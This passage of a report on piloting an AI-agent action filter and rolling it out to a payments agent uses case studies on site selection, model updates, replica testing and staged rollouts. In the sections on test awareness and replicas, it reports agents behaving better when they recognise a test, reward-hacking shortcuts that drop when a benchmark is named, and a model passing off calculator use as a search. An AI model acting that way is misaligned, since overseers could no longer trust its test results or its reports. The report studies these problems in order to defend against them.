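| AI model | The version in use during the pilot | Whichever version is in use at rollout |

The payments agent differs from the pilot system on all five conditions, but each of the pilot's findings depends on only some of them. Added delay depends mainly on load and integrations, the false-block rate on what users ask for, and attack resistance on the attackers and the model. The firm can therefore check the conditions behind each finding instead of accepting or rejecting the whole pilot.

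Integration problems are easy to overlook because each connection may work well by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents often consist of tightly coupled components, so small, unnoticed incompatibilities can make a system fail. In one of their hypothetical cases, a minor flaw in how agents hand over tasks makes them replan repeatedly until the extra messages strain the system. The filter could cause a similar problem if its decision arrives late. The payments agent may assume that a payment has failed and propose it again, and the supplier may get the money twice, whereas the same fault in the document assistant would save a file twice.

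### Which findings usually carry over

| Invented finding from the pilot | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The filter crashes on very long requests | Usually | The fault is in the filter |
| The inventory missed jobs that software starts by itself | The lesson does, but the list doesn't | The payments agent probably has scheduled jobs too, but different ones |
| Reviewers needed two days of training | Mostly | They need the same skills, although payment cases may be harder |
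| The filter blocks 0.5% of legitimate actions | Often not | The payments agent does different work |
| The filter adds two seconds to an action | Not under heavier load | Requests have to queue |
| None of the test attacks succeeded | Least of all | Attackers will try harder, and the model may change |

Control failures found in the pilot are more likely to recur on critical systems than successes are. If a planted instruction gets past the filter on the document assistant, similar wording will probably get past it on the payments agent. If the instruction fails on the assistant, the firm has learned much less, because attackers can exploit other actions on the payments agent.

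#### False blocks

The firm can make a rough forecast by adjusting for the kinds of action each agent takes. In weeks 3 and 4, the filter stopped 0.525% of the assistant's actions wrongly. Suppose 90% of those actions stayed inside the firm, with a false-block rate of 0.25%, and the other 10% affected outsiders, with a rate of 3%. If 60% of the payments agent's actions affect outsiders, its expected rate is

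0.4 × 0.25% + 0.6 × 3% = 1.9%.

That means 190 false blocks a day, compared with about 50 at the assistant's average rate. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take nine and a half hours a day instead of two and a half.

The adjustment assumes that an action affecting outsiders is equally hard to judge on both systems. Sending a contract to a law firm and changing a supplier's bank details both affect outsiders, but the filter may handle them very differently. The pilot also provides no data on actions the assistant never takes.

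#### Delay under load

Delay grows slowly at first and then very quickly as a system approaches its capacity. Suppose the filter checks one action at a time and takes two seconds on average, so it can handle 1,800 an hour. For requests that arrive at random and take varying times to check, a standard queueing formula gives

average delay = checking time ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use).

| Traffic | Capacity in use | Average delay |
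|---|---|---|
| Document assistant, 250 an hour | 14% | 2.3 seconds |
| Payments agent on a normal day, 1,250 an hour | 69% | 6.5 seconds |
| Payments agent on payday, 1,700 an hour | 94% | 36 seconds |
| Both agents on payday, 1,950 an hour | 108% | Grows until the rush ends |

In a pilot on the assistant, the filter would appear to add just over two seconds, but the firm would need more capacity before its first payday. Adding servers would solve this problem, but only if the firm knew about it in advance.

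### Evidence from energy programmes

Even a long series of careful trials can mislead if their sites are unusual. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this effect in a programme that Opower ran with US electricity suppliers. Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for using less. Households were chosen at random to receive the letters, so each trial gave a sound estimate for its own site. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 trials with 58 suppliers, covering 8.6 million households.

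Allcott used detailed data from about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average result at the next 101. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the early sites but by only 1.26% at the later ones.

He also adjusted his predictions for differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating. One method still predicted savings of about 1.7%, which was 0.41 percentage points too high. Another predicted 1.9%, which was 0.66 points too high and less accurate than making no adjustment. For a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The errors are also a reason not to rely heavily on the firm's adjusted forecast of 1.9% for false blocks.

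The early sites were favourable for several reasons:

- Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly.
- Suppliers often started with households that used a lot of electricity and had more to cut, then extended the programme to others.
- Suppliers owned by private investors tended to wait for evidence from elsewhere, and their customers responded less.

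Apart from the choice of heavy users, little of this was deliberate. Opower's founders had little idea how results would vary. They began with personal contacts and approached 50 to 100 suppliers to sign up the first ten. The supplier characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline over time, so a better checklist would not have removed most of the error.

The letters saved electricity at all 111 sites, as the early results had suggested, but the savings ranged from 0.5% to 2.63%. Such differences average out across many randomly chosen sites, but a firm that generalises from one pilot must assume that the pilot system and the critical system would give the same result, which Allcott considers rarely plausible.

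#### How a control pilot could go wrong in the same way

The hypothetical firm gave candidate systems points for having a willing owner and for doing little harm if they failed. These criteria are sensible for a safe pilot, but they also select for favourable conditions. A willing owner probably has staff who label flagged actions promptly, explain what they were trying to do and tolerate a few false blocks. A simple system has fewer unusual tasks for the filter to misjudge. Both make the filter look easier to run than it would be in a reluctant department with complicated work.

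Selection can also make a control look worse than it is. A department that volunteers for every security project may already have good protections, leaving the filter little to add.

If the engineers who built the filter run the pilot, its results partly measure their skill. Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two large trials of an operation on a neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials found that the operation worked fairly well, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better with drugs.

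Allcott suggests choosing sites at random or trying harder to recruit reluctant ones. A company with 40 low-stakes agents could pick four at random and add one whose owner objects. The results would better represent the other 35, but not the critical systems, which the company excluded from the selection. The invented firm has only three agents, so random selection would help it little, but it could still ask its most sceptical department to go first when enforcement begins.

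#### Why effects shrink at scale

Researchers who study social programmes call it a "voltage drop" when a programme has less effect in wider use than in its trial. *What Can We Learn From Experiments?* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2017) groups the causes under statistical inference, the participants and the situation in which they take part.

Impressive early results are partly luck. If a firm tries five similar filters and keeps the one with the fewest false blocks, it will probably do somewhat worse in its next test. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend repeating a study before acting on it, and report that even two independent successes can make a surprising first result much more credible. For the firm, a second pilot by a different team would be more informative than a longer first pilot.

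Participants may differ from the wider population because those who expect to benefit are more likely to sign up. They may also follow instructions better than most people would. Patients in a medical trial, for example, usually get closer supervision than they would in ordinary care.

Conditions change when the original researchers hand a programme over to a larger organisation. Early Head Start, a US programme for families with young children, improved children's readiness for school in high-quality trials. At larger scale, home visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child. Less time on those activities was associated with weaker results. A filter could become less effective in a similar way if its engineers answer every question within an hour during the pilot, but payments staff later have to call a general help desk.

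Letters about electricity and visits to families are only an analogy for security, and they differ too much from an action filter to predict how much its performance would fall. They do show that careful measurement at a convenient site can overstate results elsewhere, even when nobody intends it to. Security may be worse in one respect, because an attacker, unlike a household that receives a letter, can study a control to find a way to defeat it.

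### Attackers who had no reason to try

A criminal's effort depends on the likely reward, so a quiet pilot on a low-value system reveals little about determined attackers. An attack is worth attempting for money if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack.

Suppose a tailored attack costs $5,000 in time and tools and has a 5% chance of success. If the document assistant's files would sell for $2,000, the expected gain is $100, so a sensible criminal wouldn't attempt it. If the payments agent could send out $400,000, the expected gain is $20,000, which gives the criminal good reason to spend weeks attacking the same filter.

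The calculation is less reassuring if the assistant offers a route to something more valuable, as Microsoft's test account did. Some attackers also have aims other than money, and criminals can spread their costs over many victims. If 100 firms use the same commercial filter, an attack that costs $200,000 to develop costs $2,000 per firm.

The firm's red team can make up for some of the missing effort, but its incentives also differ from a criminal's. Testers with two days for a document assistant may stop when they run out of obvious ideas, whereas a criminal can continue as long as the expected reward justifies it.

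### Models that change after the pilot

A pilot tests a combination of the agent's model, the filter's model, the rules and the connected tools. The firm running the pilot may soon have to replace parts of that combination. Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days later, on 17 November. If the firm replaced both its agent's model and its filter's model that often, at different times, one of them would change about every 37 days. At least one change would probably happen during an eight-week pilot.

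A new version of a model can behave quite differently even when its name suggests a small update. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour in OpenAI's models, such as lying to users about tool use. The rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

A newer model may resist planted instructions better. But a more capable agent may also take longer sequences of actions, or find ways of doing a task that the rules don't cover. Old tests can also stop being useful, as happened with Anthropic's first set of attacks on its browser agent. The firm could ask its supplier to keep the tested version available. That would give the firm time to run new tests, but it would also delay any security improvements in the new model.

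### Agents that recognise a test

An AI agent may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. The firm's red team works on a copy of the document assistant with invented contacts and no internet access, which could reveal that it is a test. The red team will underestimate the danger if the agent is more careful there than in real work, and overestimate it if the agent is less careful.

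Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. Giving the correct purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from giving an incorrect one.

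*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models, which peralice calls very tentative. When a line was added to a task's instructions identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, but it suggests that a single update can change how much a test's wording affects the result.

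Developers don't always publish enough to correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits linked this awareness to a choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

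Monitoring may not fully make up for unreliable tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

At the invented firm, the red team's results are the most exposed to this problem. Results from ordinary work are less exposed because that work is real. Comparing attacks with the filter on and off helps somewhat, since the artificial setting is the same both times. But the agent might refuse so many attacks in that setting that few are left to test the filter.

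### Tests that bridge the gap

The firm can narrow most of these gaps before it connects the filter to the payments agent.

| Gap | Bridging test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Different users and actions | Run the filter on recorded payment actions | Nobody has to react to a block |
| Heavier load | Send requests at payday speed, then at twice that speed | Invented traffic may omit retries and slow replies from the bank |
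| More integrations | Build a replica of the payments agent with a stand-in for the bank | The stand-in may accept what the bank would reject |
| Stronger attackers | Give a red team the expected attacker's time, money and knowledge | Attackers may develop new methods later |
| Text from outsiders | Pilot the filter on the customer-support agent | The support agent can't send money |
| A new model | Repeat the main tests after every change | The tests cover only known problems |
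| Awareness of a test | Base the tests on real requests | Real requests contain confidential data |

#### Recorded actions and load

The recorded actions are the easiest place to start. The payments agent takes about 300,000 actions a month, and at the forecast rate of 1.9% the filter would wrongly flag 5,700 of them. Reviewing every one would take 285 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 400 flags would take 20 hours and would be enough to estimate the share of flags that are legitimate to within about five percentage points. The firm needs to protect the copied records as carefully as the payments agent itself, because they contain bank details.

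If the recorded actions produce 190 false blocks a day and the document assistant's rate implies 50, the firm should plan for 190, because that number comes from the work the filter will have to judge. Like observation mode, the test can't show how people would react to real blocks.

For the load test, the firm can send the same records to the filter at 1,700 an hour and then at 3,400. It should also delay some of the stand-in bank's replies to see whether the agent proposes the same payment twice.

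#### A replica of the payments agent

OpenAI's experience suggests that a replica can be useful but needs careful checking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write another. The company then uses these replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, from which OpenAI had removed identifying information.

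The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least that much, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in only seven. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

The largest errors were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, their largest error for that model would have been a factor of about 2.5.

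The firm should therefore put most of its effort into making the replica's tools realistic. The stand-in bank should reject some payments, time out occasionally and return the same error messages as the real one. The firm can check the replica by running the current payments agent on last month's requests and comparing the results with the actual ones. If the replica can't reproduce last month's results, its forecast for the filter isn't very reliable.

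When OpenAI tested coding agents on 120,000 records of its employees' work, it used another AI model to imitate the agents' tools. At first, the imitations passed for real records only 11.6% of the time in a direct comparison. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would produce, after OpenAI gave the imitating model the relevant code, earlier tool responses and read-only access to some data.

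Tests built from real requests are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from evaluations, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations.

Testing in a replica can still miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and says the method can't replace red-teaming. If the same limit applied to the payments agent's actions, a fault just below that rate could occur about 18 times a year without showing up in the replica.

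#### A better-funded red team

The firm can use the expected gain from attacking the payments agent as a starting point for the red team's budget. With the earlier figures, a criminal might rationally spend up to $20,000, so two days of testing would be too little. The firm could pay two testers for several weeks and give them real invoice layouts, the replica and a private copy of the filter to practise on. If the filter is a popular commercial product, attackers may spend even more than that, and the firm could share the cost of testing with the supplier or other customers.

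The testers should try to make the replica send money to an account they control. They should also try to get past the telephone check on new bank details. If they fail, that would support using the filter against today's methods, but the firm would need to repeat the test as new attacks appear.

#### The support agent and later changes

A pilot on the support agent would test the filter on live text from strangers, which the replica lacks, and at 40,000 actions a day. But a customer who wants a refund writes differently from a criminal who forges an invoice, so good results there would not replace the red team. If the recorded actions, the replica and the red team have already revealed a serious fault, the firm should fix it before spending another eight weeks on this pilot.

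Most of this work can happen during the document assistant's pilot, since it needs only records and a separate copy of the payments agent. If the firm waits until the pilot ends and then spends four weeks on the work, the delay adds about $4,600 in expected losses, assuming a breach would cost $2 million.

The firm should keep the replica afterwards so that, whenever the agent's or the filter's model changes, it can rerun the recorded actions, the saved cases and the red team's best attacks before the new version handles real payments. If that takes two days, the firm can do it every few weeks. Repeating several weeks of red-teaming each time would be too expensive, so the firm might reserve that for a major new model or a new permission, such as opening supplier accounts.

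## Extending the control to critical systems

After the pilot and the tests on a replica of the payments agent, the hypothetical firm has to decide whether to let the filter block real payments. If it does, it shouldn't switch the filter on for every payment at once. Security companies with far more testing than this firm could afford have caused very large outages that way.

### The decision meeting

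The executive who signed the pilot plan should decide whether to extend the control to critical systems, because they can fund the rollout and will answer for the result. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, also treats deployment as partly a business matter. It asks senior business leaders to approve the written deployment procedures at least once a year. The guide is for software manufacturers, but much of it suits a firm's own systems.

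The pilot's leader presents the evidence but has no vote after spending months on the filter. Everyone at the meeting should already have read:

- the results against the exit criteria, including any the filter missed
- the forecasts of false blocks and delay from recorded payments, and the red team's results on the replica
- each fault the team found, and whether it has fixed it
- the time it took to switch the filter off on the replica
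- a rollout plan with names, dates and a budget
- the state of the interim protections, such as telephone checks on new bank details

The payments agent's owner, the head of finance and the head of security may all object, but each has to write down what would remove the objection. They should write "I'll accept it when reviewers can clear payday's blocks the same day" rather than "The filter isn't ready", which gives nobody anything to fix. The head of security should also be able to object to a delay, or every objection will favour waiting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that policies define who owns the risk of an AI agent. If the executive chooses to wait, the risk they own includes a fraudulent payment in the meantime.

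| Decision | When it makes sense | Protection for payments until the filter is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | The results meet the criteria and the firm has funded the rollout | Telephone checks until the last stage ends |
| Amend | The team knows the fault and can fix it within weeks | Telephone checks, with a new decision date |
| Repeat | A specific question needs another trial | Telephone checks and lower payment limits |
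| Stop | Attackers beat the filter easily, or it costs more than it saves | Permanent telephone checks, or a different control |

Suppose the recorded payments confirm the forecast of 190 false blocks a day, and the head of finance objects to the hours of review. The engineers find that the filter misreads the references on many regular invoices. They correct the rule, which cuts the forecast to 80 false blocks a day, or four hours of review, and the filter still catches all the saved attacks. The executive then approves the extension and pays for a half-time reviewer.

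### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs a component called a sensor on each computer it protects. On 19 July 2024, an update to the software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Withdrawing it didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows sensors back online.

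The update contained new detection rules of a type CrowdStrike had already tested. It ran a stress test in March and then released four such rules without trouble. But as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the rules had 21 fields and the sensor supplied data for only 20. The earlier rules and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required that value, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read it.

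The four successful releases provided no evidence about this fault, however many machines they reached, because none of them used the field. Similarly, the hypothetical firm could run its filter on the document assistant for a year without testing how the filter handles foreign-currency payments.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff. It didn't stage its detection rules, which it designed for responding quickly to new threats. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the machines first, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 of them, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the rollout before it reached the rest.

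CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger groups. It waits after each step to see the effects, and withdraws the rule if there are problems. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates. CrowdStrike also fixed the mismatch and began testing every field with a real value. These changes matter as much as the staging, because staging limits the damage from a fault that testing has missed only after some computers have crashed.

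### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a great many websites. It has published detailed reports on several outages that began with its own changes.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2019 | A new firewall rule in observation mode | Traffic fell by about 80%, and the outage lasted 27 minutes |
| 18 November 2025 | An oversized data file for the AI model that detects bots | Widespread errors for about three hours |
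| 5 December 2025 | Switching off an internal testing tool | Errors on 28% of web traffic for 25 minutes |
| 20 February 2026 | An automatic clean-up of customers' internet addresses | A quarter of the address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare went offline, some for about five hours |

The 2019 case shows that a control can cause an outage even in observation mode. Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the rule blocked nothing, but the servers still had to run it, and it used up their processing capacity. Cloudflare tried new software on its own employees and then on a few non-paying customers before releasing it worldwide, but firewall rules skipped those steps and reached every server within seconds.

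In November 2025, a gradual rollout made an outage at Cloudflare worse. The company was changing permissions on a database one part at a time, and the updated parts produced a file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates pushed the file over a limit of 200 items, although the model normally used about 60. The database change was gradual, but the file went to the whole network every few minutes. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. So if the invented firm introduces a new source for its list of trusted suppliers, it has to roll out the resulting list in stages too.

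The December outage happened while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually introducing a change that the firewall needed to examine larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off through a system that updates every server in seconds. Cloudflare had used this off switch safely many times, but never on this kind of rule, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

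The change that caused the December outage could have waited, and the one that protected customers was rolled out gradually, so the outage doesn't show that urgent protection is too dangerous to hurry. The other faulty updates weren't emergencies either. CrowdStrike's was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, the 2019 rule was a minor revision, and the November file was a routine refresh. They went out quickly because each company released every change of that type quickly.

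After the December outage, Cloudflare promised in *Code Orange* (2025) to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. Each team has to define measures of success and failure, a rollout plan, and the steps to take if something goes wrong. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the previous version. Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) on 1 May that the work was complete. For one major service, changes now go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. Microsoft similarly added stages, longer waits and earlier crash detection to Azure Front Door, its own traffic service.

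A change made as part of Cloudflare's repair programme caused the February outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a clean-up task that should have removed only the address blocks marked for deletion. Because of a bug, it began to delete all the blocks. It deleted them gradually, so about 1,100 of 4,306 were gone when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. An automatic stop would have limited the damage much further. Restoring the last of the deleted blocks took more than four hours because the fast rollback that Cloudflare was building wasn't ready.

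The companies at fault wrote these reports. The reports cover only changes that went wrong, so they don't show how many faults staged releases normally catch. But they describe in detail how the changes failed, and in each case a smaller first step would have hurt fewer people.

### How long each stage should last

A stage should last until the filter has handled enough actions to reveal the faults that worry the firm. Amazon's cloud business sets both a minimum time and a minimum number of requests. It typically waits at least an hour after a change reaches a single server and at least 12 hours after it reaches the first region, according to an Amazon account quoted by the software company Graphite.

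By the rule of three, the firm needs about 60,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that randomly affects one action in 20,000.

| Where the filter is blocking | Actions a day | Time to see a 1-in-1,000 fault | Time to see a 1-in-20,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | 2,000 | 1.5 days | 30 days |
| Support agent | 40,000 | Under an hour | 1.5 days |
| Payments agent | 10,000 | Under 3 hours | 6 days |
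| A tenth of payments | 1,000 | 3 days | 60 days |

Testing the filter on the support agent is by far the quickest way to find rare faults in the filter itself, but it can't reveal faults specific to payments. Testing on the replica may reveal some of those, and the rest will appear only when the filter starts blocking real payments.

The stage that filters only a tenth of payments can be short, because it helps mainly with common faults and with faults like CrowdStrike's that affect everything at once, and both kinds show up quickly. Extending it to the full 60 days would cost about $8,900 in expected losses on the unfiltered nine-tenths, given the earlier figures and a $2 million breach. It also wouldn't spare the firm the rare fault, which first appears after 20,000 filtered payments on average. That takes 20 days on a tenth of the traffic and two days on all of it.

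The times in the table also hold only if somebody notices the fault. If the firm checks its accounts for duplicate payments only at the end of the month, it will miss them during a three-day stage. During the rollout, it should compare payments with invoices every day.

### A rollout plan for the invented firm

| Stage | Length | Actions the filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe the support and payments agents, including on a payday | 7 days | 350,000 |
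| 2. Block for a tenth of the support agent's customers | 2 days | 8,000 |
| 3. Block for all of the support agent's customers | 2 days | 80,000 |
| 4. Block for a tenth of payments | 3 days | 3,000 |
| 5. Block for half of payments | 3 days | 15,000 |
| 6. Block for all payments, with extra staff on call | 6 days | 60,000 |

The plan takes 23 days if nothing goes wrong. In stages 4 and 5, the firm divides payments by supplier so an action the filter blocks can't get through on a second attempt. The extra staff should stay on call until the filter has run in blocking mode through a payday.

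The firm can let the filter block changes to suppliers' bank details as soon as stage 1 ends, rather than waiting for stage 4. Staff already telephone the supplier before making any such change, so a false block does little harm, and a successful attack would be very expensive.

#### Automatic stops

CISA and its partners recommend setting acceptable error rates in advance, along with who responds and who hears about it next. They add that a rollout may need the equivalent of an emergency stop button. The firm could begin with these conditions:

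| Signal | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| More than 1% of decisions take over 30 seconds in any ten minutes | Go back to the last working version and alert operations |
| Flagged actions reach three times the day's forecast | Add no more suppliers, and alert the reviewer and security |
| The agent proposes the same payment twice | Hold the second payment and add no more suppliers |
| A saved attack gets past the filter in a daily test | Go back to the last version that caught it and alert security |

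None of these responses turns the filter off. If a burst of flagged actions could do that, an attacker could send one on purpose to disable the filter. Cloudflare's systems now fall back on the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, they either let traffic through or block it, depending on which does less harm in that service. The firm can combine the two for the payments agent by letting routine payments to known suppliers through and holding everything else for a person to review.

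#### Rollback

A person should still be able to return the filter to observation mode, and the team should practise this on the replica with every type of rule. Cloudflare's switch failed on the one type of rule it had never been used on. The switch also has to work when other systems fail. In 2019, and again in both of the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own login protections delayed the engineers trying to fix the problem. The company has since created backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

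For payments, the firm also needs a list of blocked actions sorted by deadline, and enough staff to work through it the same day.

The firm will keep changing the filter's rules after stage 6, and CrowdStrike's crash came from this kind of routine update. Each change should go through a shorter version of the same stages. Most of this process has to be automatic if changes are frequent. In 2019, for example, Cloudflare was handling a firewall rule change about every three hours.

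### When a known hole is open

A slow rollout sometimes leaves the firm open to an attack it knows about. CISA and its partners warn that publishing a fix can increase the danger, because attackers can study it to find the vulnerability. The last customers to receive the fix are then exposed to attackers who have learned of the vulnerability from it.

Graham-Cumming's 2019 list of repairs kept an emergency route for sending rules worldwide during active attacks. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a commentary on that outage, points out that Cloudflare could therefore reduce sudden global changes but never eliminate them. That seems right, and it's a good reason to use the route rarely. Cloudflare now considers near-instant changes "rarely necessary".

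Suppose criminals find a wording that gets past the firm's filter, and the engineers write a rule that stops it. Until the rule reaches the payments agent, there is a 10% chance each day of a $2 million theft. Waiting six days would cost about $940,000 in expected losses, so the firm can't go through the normal rollout stages.

A 15-minute trial on the support agent would cost only about $2,100. The rule would check about 1,250 actions during the trial, enough to reveal a crash or any fault that affects more than about one action in 400. If one emergency rule in 50 has a fault that would stop payments for a day, at a cost of $200,000, skipping the trial costs $4,000 on average, so the trial is worthwhile if it catches more than about half of those faults. If the chance of a theft were 30% a day, the trial would cost more than it could save, and the rule should be applied to payments immediately.

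The firm can also pause the payments agent, or hold only the type of payment that the criminals are exploiting. Cloudflare doesn't have this option, because it can't ask its customers to close their websites for an hour. Pausing the agent for an hour on a normal day delays about 1,250 actions, but most invoices can wait that long, so a pause is often better than leaving the vulnerability open or deploying an untested rule.

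Two named people should approve each use of the emergency route, and it should carry only the change that fixes the vulnerability. Related cleanup, such as the change to Cloudflare's testing tool, should go through the normal stages. A rule deployed through the emergency route should expire after a week unless it has passed those stages by then. If staff use the emergency route every few days, the normal one is probably too slow.

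### Pilots that never end

A pilot can also finish without anybody making a decision. The filter keeps running on the document assistant, and the payments agent never gets it. There are several ways for this to happen at the invented firm:

- **No money for the rollout.** The pilot came out of a research budget, and nobody has set aside money for the half-time reviewer.
- **No owner.** The pilot's leader has moved to another job, and the payments agent's owner never agreed to take the filter.
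- **No deadline.** Each month there is a sensible reason to wait for the next model or the next quarter's results.
- **False comfort.** A report to the board lists the filter as "in place", so nobody asks when it will reach payments.

False comfort is probably the most dangerous, because it removes the pressure to fix the others. An overall percentage can also hide the gap.

| Systems where the filter is blocking | Share of all agents' actions | Share of payments |
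|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | 4% | 0% |
| Document assistant and support agent | 81% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

A board that hears "81% coverage" would reasonably assume that the money is safe.

There is no reliable count of how often control pilots stall. Organisations have little reason to announce that they tested a safeguard and never followed up, so published cases would understate the problem. Yeske's figures for the US Department of Defense show that wide rollouts can be slow, but not how many of them began as pilots or how many have stopped.

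In July 2019 Cloudflare promised to roll out its firewall rules in stages, and in December 2025 it admitted that it had not applied its staged process to configuration changes. It may have kept the promise for firewall rules and never extended the practice to other changes, or the practice may have lapsed. Either way, Cloudflare left much of its network exposed for six years to a danger it knew from experience. This one case, from an unusually open company, can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that expertise and painful experience aren't enough to ensure staged rollouts.

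The simplest remedy is to approve the rollout budget at the same time as the pilot budget. The firm may not need the rollout money if the filter fails, but without it, even a successful pilot can leave critical systems unchanged. The plan should also name the person who will own the filter on the payments agent, and that person should take part in the pilot from the start.

The team's authority to continue the pilot without a decision should also expire on the pilot's end date. The filter should stay on, because switching it off would only remove protection from the document assistant. If the executive hasn't chosen one of the four options by that date, the question goes to the board, along with the consequences of waiting.

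Cloudflare publicly promised to finish its main repairs by the end of March 2026, and announced a month after that deadline that they were done. It had also put the repairs ahead of all its other work after two embarrassing outages, so the deadline is probably only part of the reason they were finished.

Most firms won't want to publish their gaps, because attackers could read the list, but they can give the board a one-page record every quarter. For each system, the record should show the share of actions the filter checks, whether the filter blocks actions or only observes them, who owns the gap, and when it will close. The payments agent should have its own line at the top, even while the filter checks none of its actions.
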